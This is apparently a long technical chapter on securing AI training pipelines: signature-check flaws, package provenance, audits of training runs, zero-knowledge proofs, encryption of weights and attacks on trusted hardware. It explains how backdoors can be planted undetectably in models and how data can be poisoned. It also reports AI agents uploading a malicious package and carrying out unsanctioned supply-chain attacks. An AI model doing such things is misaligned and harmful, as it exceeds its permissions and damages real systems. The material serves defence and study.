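Supermicro's controllers also had a flaw in the signature check itself. Before installing new software, a controller took Supermicro's public key from the software it was already running. It then read a table in the new file that listed which parts the signature covered, hashed those parts, and checked the signature against the hash.

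The table was the weak point because it came from the file the controller was supposed to check. Suppose the email company's checker read the locations of the signed shards from each download. An attacker could put a genuine copy of shard 3 in an unused folder, point the checker to it, and leave an altered shard where the training program would load it. The signature on the genuine copy would be valid, but the company would train on the altered shard.

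NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly got around the fix and found a similar flaw in another Supermicro product. Supermicro fixed both, and Binarly got around those fixes too. Supermicro released a third round of fixes in January 2026. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) judges that this round solved the problem, after more than a year.

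Binarly sells tools that detect such flaws, but it ran altered software on a real board, and Supermicro confirmed the flaws Binarly reported. An attacker first needs administrator access to the controller, so the flaws mainly help an existing intruder gain lasting control of the server. For one of the 2025 flaws, CISA had recorded no known exploitation by 20 September of that year, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

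On one of the two boards Ivanov examined, the controller now checks that the table it reads is among the parts it hashes, so altering the table changes the hash. On the other, the new checks run in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of its protected area, and Ivanov warns that an intruder with full control of that system could bypass them.

Supermicro also kept its old signing key. The boards now reject older software, but only because its layout fails the new checks. Ivanov recommends changing the key as well. If the new software trusted only a new key, every old version would fail the signature check, whatever its layout.

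Binarly advises administrators to compare a download's hash with the one Supermicro provides before installing it. This protects an honest administrator from a tampered download, but it doesn't stop an intruder, who will skip the comparison when uploading his own file.

Anyone who builds a verifier should test it with files it ought to reject. The email company could change one byte in each of the dataset's five files in turn, then delete a file, add one, and point the manifest at a copy in another folder. A test with genuine files would not have revealed Supermicro's flaw, because the controllers accepted those files correctly.

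### Signatures that nobody checks

The malicious Axios versions should have been easier to catch than the TanStack ones. The attackers uploaded them by hand with a stolen token. *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on the personal blog AutoDoc Security Notes, reports that they lacked the provenance that genuine Axios releases have. If so, requiring provenance would have made OpenAI's signing job reject the malicious version.

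The malicious Mistral package on PyPI left a similar clue. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that the project's repository had no version label, code change or release job for version 2.4.6. PyPI distributed it anyway. On Linux, the package began collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded it. The malicious npm versions failed only because the attackers had left out a file their code needed.

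Few people will look up every package's release history, so installation tools have to do it for them. A tool could refuse a new version that lacks provenance if earlier versions had it. Refusing everything without provenance would block too much legitimate software. Going by the blog's account, the narrower rule would have stopped the malicious Axios versions. It would also raise false alarms when a project changes how it publishes, so someone has to be able to approve exceptions.

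After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing software that validates the provenance of new packages. This is sensible, but it alone would not have stopped the TanStack packages, because their provenance was valid.

### What a verifier may conclude

Suppose the email company checks the signature on all the files it is about to train on, using a tool that works correctly, and the result is "valid". Unless somebody has broken the hash function or the signature method, this result shows only that somebody or something able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes at some time in the past.

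| Additional evidence | What the company may also conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate in the university group's name | An authority tied the key to that name | A thief or a hijacked program used the key |
| A transparency log entry dated 3 March | The signature existed by 3 March | The data were already poisoned |
| An up-to-date revocation list without the certificate | Nobody had revoked the certificate when the list came out | The group hasn't noticed a theft |
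| An unexpired statement of the latest version | The group's records showed no newer version when it signed the statement | The latest version has a flaw that nobody has found |
| Provenance from an isolated build system | The system made the file from the recorded inputs | The inputs were malicious |

The company can rely on the log entry only if it trusts the log's date, and on the provenance only if it trusts the build system. Even with all five, it can't conclude that an email labelled harmless is harmless.

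### Why signatures are still worth checking

No attacker in these cases changed a signed file on its way to a user whose software checked signatures correctly. A handful of public incidents is weak evidence, but we would expect the same result from the mathematics of digital signatures.

This protection extends to mirrors, which are sites that keep copies of popular files to spread the load. If a dataset has 20 mirrors and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Without signatures, a compromised mirror could serve poisoned data. A user who checks signatures can download from any mirror and has to trust only the publisher.

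Attacking the publisher usually takes more work than replacing an unsigned file on a mirror the attacker controls. The TanStack attacker had to combine three weaknesses, but only had to do so once, and the malware then spread to more than 170 packages.

AI agents may reduce the work further. During a misconfigured security evaluation at Anthropic, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI that ran on 15 real systems before the site removed it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026). In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

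Signatures also help after a break-in. Investigators could see from the TanStack provenance exactly which release job the attacker had hijacked. OpenAI could review its notarizations for unexpected software, and revoking one certificate would block forged programs that nobody had found yet. A publisher who doesn't sign has no certificate to revoke, and can only warn users and hope they delete the bad copies.

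## Checking which data and code produced a model

Suppose the email company pays an outside firm to train its fraud filter. It sends the firm the university group's signed dataset and receives a signed model. Both signatures are valid, but they don't show that the firm trained the model on that dataset. The firm could have added 250 emails of its own, skipped half the training to save money, or returned a model it already had. A signed provenance record naming the dataset doesn't prove that the firm used it, because the firm's own training service generated the record.

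### Why rebuilding the model is hard

An independent party can check much ordinary software by rebuilding it from the same source code and comparing hashes. The first obstacle to doing this with models is that repeating a training run takes as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined.

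Training programs also start from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs normally produce different models. An easy fix is for the trainer to record the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices, and for the auditor to reuse it.

The arithmetic is harder to reproduce. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

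(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result. Adding 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounding the sum to 16 bits gives 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and different types of processor split them differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software and seed, but the weights diverged, so the hashes of the finished models wouldn't match.

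Repeated runs on the same type of processor did match. The email company's filter is small, so a second firm could probably retrain it on matching hardware and compare hashes. A large model needs a check that takes less compute than retraining.

### Re-running part of the training

Developers routinely save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training. Choi and colleagues propose that the trainer give an auditor the checkpoints, data and code. The auditor picks a segment of the training, such as the one between checkpoints 5 and 6, then trains from checkpoint 5 on the data listed for that segment and checks whether the result is close to checkpoint 6.

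Re-running every segment would cost too much, so they added a cheap test that works on all of them. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on text it has never seen. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = (average error on unseen data) − (error on d)

M is the model's error on unseen text minus its error on text from the latest training segment. If those errors are 3.2 and 3.0, M is 0.2. M should jump just after the model trains on that segment and then fade. Checkpoints that a trainer has invented don't show this pattern.

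A dishonest trainer might also look for an innocent dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the hashes of all the data. Changing one email in the dataset then changes the starting weights and the entire order of the training data.

When the auditor samples 1% of the data, these tests use 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any re-runs. On a model with 124 million parameters, they detected spliced training runs and missing data. They can't detect extra data because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Re-running the right segment would reveal an addition, but a trainer who adds a little data in a few segments will probably escape detection. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, so 250 added emails might well go unnoticed.

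Srivastava and colleagues instead make the auditor's weights match the trainer's exactly. Both sides calculate with extra digits and then round. This can still produce a mismatch. For example, if they round to whole numbers and the trainer's processor gets 2.4999 while the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such close cases, here "down", and the auditor rounds the same way.

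The two sides can now compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range that contains the first disagreement. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the step where the runs diverged, and a judge has to repeat only that step. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, which took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as normal training.

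*Verde* (2025), a newer system, handles the differences between processors with a library of operations that give the same result on all of them. Several trainers do the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement, so the check works as long as at least one trainer is honest.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, allow for small differences between training runs. They measure how much the gradients, the values used to calculate each change to the weights, differ between honest runs on different processors. An auditor re-runs random intervals of training and rejects any larger difference. No attack they tried succeeded, including one that tried to change chosen predictions while staying within the limit. That attack got past the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

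These results are encouraging, but Su and colleagues designed both the defence and its tests. They don't claim to catch changes too small to show in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored state (the running averages that many training methods keep).

### Signed logs of every update

Auditing is easier if the trainer produces evidence during the training run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed, append-only log with an entry for each update of the model. Each entry contains a hash of the data used and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The weights after one update must match those before the next, which prevents the trainer from inserting an unrecorded update between them.

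Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the log uses a sketch, a much shorter set of numbers calculated from the weights. In a toy version with three weights, let

S = w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃

The weights 4, 1 and 2 give S = 12. Changing only one weight changes S, so an attacker who wants to keep it at 12 has to change at least two, for example by making the weights 2, 2 and 2. Real sketches use many such sums, so an attacker has to change many weights to keep them all the same.

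The system also re-runs randomly chosen updates and compares the results with the log. If it re-runs each update with probability p, and the trainer cheated in k updates, the chance of re-running at least one of those is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, a trainer who spreads 250 false emails over 250 updates has a 92% chance of being caught, but only about a 10% chance if he puts them all into ten updates. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of poisoned data, but they spread the changes evenly through training in their tests. It isn't clear whether poisoned data concentrated in a few updates would still create a lasting backdoor.

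The log also depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the entries. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. This is a strong assumption, since the trainer controls the computer and can study the program for as long as he likes. Their mathematical proof allows a zero-knowledge system to replace the disguised program, but they chose the program for speed.

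### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The firm could use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that it trained on the dataset with root 58. The company then wouldn't need to trust an auditor. The firm writes the training as equations, commits to the numbers in them with short fingerprints, and answers random challenges about the equations.

Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which verifies a huge sum without adding it up. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is such a sum. For a toy version, let

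f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

The prover claims that f adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a formula, g(x) = 5x + 3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number, 4, and computes g(4) = 23. The prover sends f(4, y) = 7y + 8, and the verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23.
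3. The verifier picks another random number, 6. The prover's formula gives 7 × 6 + 8 = 50, and the verifier computes f(4, 6) = 8 + 18 + 24 = 50 independently.

A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 4x + 4. Two different straight lines meet at at most one point, so a random number from a large range almost always leads to a contradiction later. The verifier computes f once instead of four times, and a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. Other parts of the proof keep the numbers secret.

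*zkDL* (2023) claimed to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Such proofs are fast to check but slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) covers much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, in which most weights stay fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving each step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slowest reported speed, 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take one processor about 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof of about 4 megabytes for a whole run. Xia and colleagues list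 its model size as not reported, so its speed can't be compared with VeriLoRA's.

In zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. This prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to the test. It doesn't show what data the model learned from, although the name suggests a proof of training. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but they estimated this total from separate operations on artificial inputs rather than timing one complete proof.

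Proving the training of a leading model from scratch is much further off. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an earlier estimate that this would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They also criticise existing proofs for using exact whole-number arithmetic, when processors use rounded arithmetic.

Their alternative is to prove only randomly chosen steps. The trainer publishes fingerprints of intermediate results during the run, while an independent device records the traffic between machines. This stops the trainer from inventing a consistent history later. They estimate that the system would add 2–10% to the trainer's costs for a model with 405 billion parameters, excluding the cost of the proofs. Nobody has built it. They list thirteen open problems and expect a working proof of concept to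 take about 36 months.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tentatively proposes re-running random samples on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature.

### Training in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment could run the training and sign an attestation that names the code and the hash of the dataset. The company would have to trust the chip's maker. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that the guarantee disappears if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

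According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most protected environments available today are in ordinary processors, where full training is often impractical. Its design therefore keeps the model, the random choices and the checks in protected hardware, and sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected graphics processor. To check the results, the protected part recomputes random samples of them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes current protected hardware as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the overhead of attested training for a large language model.

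| Method | What the company must trust | Measured cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests and some re-runs (Choi and colleagues) | The auditor, who sees the data and weights | 1.3% of training, plus re-runs | 1 billion parameters for the memorisation pattern |
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | At least one honest auditor | 1.2–1.4 times the normal time for the trainer | 117 million parameters |
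| Replay with a tolerance (Su and colleagues) | An honest majority of auditors, and an honestly measured tolerance | 14.3% more computing | A Qwen3 language model |
| Signed log with random re-runs (Liu and Sharma) | The disguised program on the trainer's computer | Up to 1.19 times the normal time | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | The cryptography and the proving software | About 1,000 times the normal time per step | 13 billion parameters |
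| Protected hardware | The chip's maker | No public figure for large language models | No public figure for large language models |

Re-running samples seems the most practical choice for a company that wants to check a training firm today. Its main weakness is that it may miss a small, concentrated change, which a proof of every step would catch.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

The company cannot rely on testing the finished model instead of checking how it was trained. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor that such testing won't detect.

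The training firm first makes an honest filter, h, and generates a key pair, sk and pk. It then builds a second filter, h*, that reads two things from each email x. One is the message, m(x). The other is a string, s(x), that the sender can hide in small choices such as spacing and punctuation. The second filter works as follows:

h*(x) = "harmless" if Verify(pk, m(x), s(x)) is "valid"

h*(x) = h(x) otherwise

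To get a fraudulent email past the filter, the attacker signs its message with sk and hides the signature in the spacing. Ordinary emails practically never contain a valid signature, so h* gives the same answers as h on them.

A tester who can only submit emails and read the answers would see a difference between the two filters only by submitting an email with a valid signature, which would have to be forged without the secret key sk. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can find even one email on which the filters disagree. The company has little reason to want this assumption to be false, because its own signed datasets and models depend on it too.

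The proof shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist. It also assumes that the tester can't look inside the model, so an inspector who has the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

In a narrower result, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can hide a backdoor in certain models even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. These models take many random measurements of each input and train only a simple final layer on them. The trainer chooses measurements that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a lattice-related problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The result doesn't extend to today's large language models.

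In that construction, the trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof of training has to cover those too. Deriving the seed from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues do, should block this attack because the trainer can no longer choose the measurements freely.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious defense in ML models* (2025). Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model answer 0 when the input is 10. A user who wants the answer for 10 picks a random number, such as 7, and asks about 17 and 7 instead. The model answers 51 and 21, and subtracting gives 30, the correct answer. The user gets it without submitting 10 or learning whether the model has a backdoor.

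This works only if the correct answers closely follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Nobody knows such a pattern for fraudulent emails, so the company can't rely on this method for its filter.

### Why the company needs both provenance and testing

Testing can't fully replace evidence about how a model was made, because a dishonest trainer can build a model that passes every feasible test. But that evidence doesn't show that the data were harmless. If the university group's dataset was already poisoned, even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would show only that the firm had trained the filter on it.

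The company therefore has to examine the data before training and test the filter afterwards, even if it can verify every step in between. It could avoid the outside firm by training the filter itself, but it would probably still start from a model somebody else trained. If that model's maker kept no checkpoints, seeds or logs, an auditor has nothing to re-run or compare.

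## Encrypting stored data and model weights, and computing on them in protected hardware

Evidence of how a model was made doesn't stop anyone from stealing it. The email company keeps its trained filter's weights in a file on its storage server, next to its customers' emails. A thief could sell the emails, or test fraudulent emails against a copy of the filter until one gets through.

### How encryption at rest works

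Encryption at rest means storing files as ciphertext. The NSA and its partners recommend AES with a 256-bit key (AES-256), which they consider resistant to quantum computers. The hard part is deciding where to keep the key, because anyone who gains access to the file could also take a key stored beside it. Many organisations use a key service, a separate and closely guarded system that holds a master key and never releases it.

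1. The training program generates a random data key, k, and encrypts the weights: c = Enc(k, D).
2. It sends k to the key service, which returns a locked copy: w = Enc(K, k).
3. The program stores c and w together and erases k.
4. When the filter starts, the program that runs it logs in to the key service and sends w.
5. The service checks that this program may read these weights, recovers k and returns it. The program then decrypts the file.

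With this arrangement, the company can replace its master key by re-encrypting a 32-byte data key instead of a 140-gigabyte model. Each dataset can also have its own key, so one leaked key exposes only one dataset. The service can log every request, which lets the company spot suspicious activity, such as a program that normally requests one key a day requesting 400 in a night.

Destroying a file's encryption key makes every encrypted copy of the file unreadable. NSA and its partners list this method, called cryptographic erase, among the ways to clear a drive before reuse. It also helps when a company has to delete emails from backups that nobody can modify. If the company encrypts each day's emails with a separate key and keeps the keys out of those backups, it can make one day's emails unreadable by destroying that day's key, without affecting the rest.

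Encryption at rest stops some thefts and does nothing about others.

| What the attacker has | Can he read the weights? |
|---|---|
| A disk stolen from the server room | No |
| A copy of the backups | No, unless the keys are in them |
| A password for the storage system only | No |
| The login of the program that runs the filter | Yes, because the key service treats him as that program |
| Full control of the machine while the filter runs | Yes, because the weights are in its memory |
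| Control of the key service | Yes, if he can also copy the files |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face found passwords and tokens in a service's settings. If such credentials also give access to the key management service, encryption offers little protection against an intruder. Each program should therefore have access only to the keys it needs.

Encryption protects a stolen disk only as well as the key is protected. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can release its key to anyone who types the right PIN, but after 32 wrong guesses it allows only one guess every ten minutes. At that rate, trying every six-digit PIN takes about 19 years. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that researchers in Berlin cut this to 20 days in November 2026 by interfering with the counter of failed guesses, without having to break the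 encryption.

### Changing a file without reading it

An intruder who can't decrypt the weights may still be able to alter them. Large files are often in counter mode, in which the program uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, s, and combines it with the plaintext, p:

c = p ⊕ s and p = c ⊕ s

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Flipping one bit of c therefore flips the same bit of p.

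Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01111110, or 126, which stands for 2¹²⁶⁻¹²⁷ = 0.5.

| | Exponent bits |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | 01111110 |
| Key stream | 10110010 |
| Ciphertext | 11001100 |
| Ciphertext after the attacker flips its first bit | 01001100 |
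| Result of decryption | 11111110 |

The new exponent is 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. One number that large can turn all of the model's answers into nonsense. The attacker doesn't need the key, but he does need to know where the weight is in the file, which is easy to work out if the model's design is public.

He can do subtler damage to the labels. A computer stores the character 1 as 00110001 and the character 0 as 00110000, so flipping the last bit changes "fraudulent" to "harmless". If the dataset is public, the attacker can download it and see where every label is. More generally, anyone who knows the plaintext p can replace it with any p′ of the same length by writing

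c′ = c ⊕ p ⊕ p′

Disk encryption usually uses a different mode, XTS, in which flipping one bit of the ciphertext scrambles a 16-byte block, or eight bfloat16 weights. An attacker can still ruin those weights but can't choose their new values.

Authenticated encryption protects against both kinds of change. A common version, AES-GCM, adds a short tag that works like a message authentication code and lets the program reject an altered file.

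Programs that use AES-GCM must never encrypt two files with the same key and starting counter, because both would then have the same key stream and

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An intruder with two checkpoints encrypted this way could see which weights had changed between them. Reuse can also let the intruder forge tags. Even if the company avoids this mistake, it needs the signed, numbered manifest to guard against rollback and against forgery by anyone who has the data key.

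### Protecting weights while a program uses them

Ordinary programs can only compute on data that is unencrypted in memory. Whoever controls the operating system can read that memory. On a rented server, so can whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers' virtual machines.

A trusted execution environment is meant to keep them out. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks other software from using that memory. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, which developers must write or adapt for it. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so the email company could run its existing software. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors but support existing machines into the early 2030s, according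 to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

The company also needs to know that the remote machine is protected before it sends any keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how remote attestation works on AMD processors.

1. The virtual machine asks a small security processor inside the main chip for a report.
2. The report contains a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, its settings and the version of the chip's firmware. The security processor signs it with a key unique to that chip.
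3. The company checks the signature through certificates that lead back to AMD's root key, and compares the hash and the version with the ones it expects.
4. If everything matches, the company sends the data key to the virtual machine.

A key service can do steps 3 and 4 automatically. If a dishonest administrator starts a different program, such as one that copies the weights to his own disk, the program's hash will be different and the service won't release the key.

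The hash covers only the virtual machine's state at startup, so if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the approved program and takes it over, the report still looks the same. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) points out that SEV-SNP also depends on AMD's security processor and on the system that distributes its keys.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which need their own protection. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that many prototypes without the manufacturer's hardware support leave data unencrypted in the graphics processor's memory. NVIDIA began shipping the H100, a graphics processor with built-in support, in 2023, according to a timeline on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk. The H100 provides its own attestation and exchanges encrypted data with the central processor.

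Much of the extra time comes from that exchange. Suppose encryption slows the link between the processors from 50 gigabytes a second to 10. Loading a 140-gigabyte model then takes 14 seconds instead of about 3, but this happens only when the program starts. An email is a few kilobytes, so sending one over the link takes almost no extra time. A program that keeps moving weights back and forth because they don't fit on the graphics processor would slow down much more.

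Companies including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly rely on protected hardware for private inference, or running a model on a user's data without letting the operator read that data. Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp. According to the Unmitigated Risk timeline, Google announced protected cloud machines with H100s in May 2025.

### Attacks through the memory slot

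Since September 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks. For example, a program that signs attestation reports might look up its private key two bits at a time in a table with four entries. An eavesdropper on the memory slot learns that the entries for 00, 01, 10 and 11 appear as the ciphertexts 3f, a1, 08 and c6. Seeing the program then use 08, 3f and c6, in that order, tells the eavesdropper that the key begins 10 00 11.

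In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this method on current servers and got Intel's signing key from a single signing operation. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They also had to control the operating system to direct the data they wanted to the one memory channel they were watching.

Two earlier attacks targeted older servers. WireTap, which also cost about $1,000, extracted a signing key from SGX. Battering RAM cost under $50 and made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. According to Keysight (2025), which sells test equipment, Battering RAM let attackers read and write SGX memory and falsify attestation on AMD machines.

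*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses a $159 board to make the memory module discard chosen writes without notifying the processor. The board doesn't read or decrypt any data. The processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly because it doesn't check whether memory is up to date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to take control of the tables that map a virtual machine's memory. They could then switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and read its memory as plaintext.

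A processor could detect stale memory with a hash tree, like the one that protects a dataset's shards. But a terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so a simple tree would have 34 levels, and every write would change a hash at every level. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, too little for a 140-gigabyte model. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers the memory encryption in current processors impossible to fix with an update.

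Both manufacturers say they do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position as in its earlier reply to WireTap and Battering RAM. In that reply, Intel suggested a stronger memory mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this mode would also stop DDRop's debug attack, but an attacker could still forge the attestation of his own virtual machine.

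The manufacturers stated these limits years before the attacks. But cloud companies sell the technology as protection from the cloud provider, whose staff are the ones who can reach the memory slots. KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for an attack. These attacks matter little to an email company that fears a hacker in the provider's network, because the hacker can't insert a circuit board over the internet. If the company fears the provider itself, or a government that can compel the provider, protected hardware gives it much less protection than advertised.

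### What a forged attestation lets an attacker claim

A thief with a genuine signing key can make an unprotected server look like a protected one. He writes a report containing the hash of the company's approved filter program, signs it and sends it to the key service. The service checks the signature and hash, then sends him the data key. If he has a copy of the encrypted weights, he can now decrypt them. He can do all this without being near the company's servers.

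The WireTap researchers similarly used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network, which then sent them its secret seed, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

A dishonest cloud company could also record every question customers ask a chatbot while promising that it can't read them. Chuang and colleagues ran an unprotected language-model application and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a graphics processor in a different computer. Attested training records would be equally easy to fake.

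DDRop lets an attacker forge a report without stealing a key. The attacker starts a malicious virtual machine and overwrites the hash that the processor recorded for it with the hash of a legitimate machine, so the processor itself signs the false report.

A key service can limit the damage by accepting reports only from listed processors in buildings the company trusts. Chuang et al. and Intel both suggest versions of this. A key stolen from a hobbyist's server would then be useless, though a technician could still tamper with a listed server.

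An attacker who can redirect the connection may not need to forge an attestation report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. In this attack, the user's computer checks a report from a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's system for WhatsApp, among others.

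### Attacks that need no visit

Manufacturers can't call software attacks out of scope so easily, because the technology exists to keep out a malicious hypervisor. Researchers published at least four such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026.

In January, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* that they could run their own code inside the virtual machine by changing where a protected program keeps its working data. AMD rated the flaw low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025.

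Shen and Qin attacked the signing keys in May. AMD's chips contain a secret root seed and derive a different key for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly:

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Newer firmware can compute the secrets of older versions by hashing, but older firmware can't reverse the hash to get the secrets of newer ones. An attacker who breaks into version 3 therefore shouldn't be able to impersonate version 5. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor of an EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and extracted the root seed at the top of the chain. An attacker with that seed can forge a report for any version, including versions that fix the flaw used to extract it. Requiring up-to-date firmware doesn't prevent this, so a cautious key service would refuse Milan processors altogether.

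*Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can redirect the security processor's reads and writes from main memory to a device the attacker controls. The chip then passes its startup checks without having set up important protections, and the attacker can read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

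| Attack | Published | What the attacker needs | Forged attestation? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical access, about $1,000 | Yes, SGX | None planned |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical access, under $50 | Yes, SEV-SNP | Stronger mode on newer Intel processors |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access, control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Yes, SGX and TDX | None planned |
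| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Not reported | Patches since July 2025 |
| Root seed extraction | May 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | Yes, EPYC Milan | Refuse Milan processors |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, control of the host, $159 | Yes, TDX | No simple patch |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Yes, SEV-SNP | Updates due in December |
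| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Not reported | Updates due in November |

The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* gives the dates for the last two updates, which are when AMD planned to give platform firmware to server makers. Customers have to wait for the server makers to pass it on.

A host can also learn a lot through side channels, such as the pattern of a program's memory accesses, without breaking the hardware's protections. *TDXRay* (2026) notes that most deployments don't try to defend against side channels. In AI systems, these patterns can depend on a model's secrets. The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

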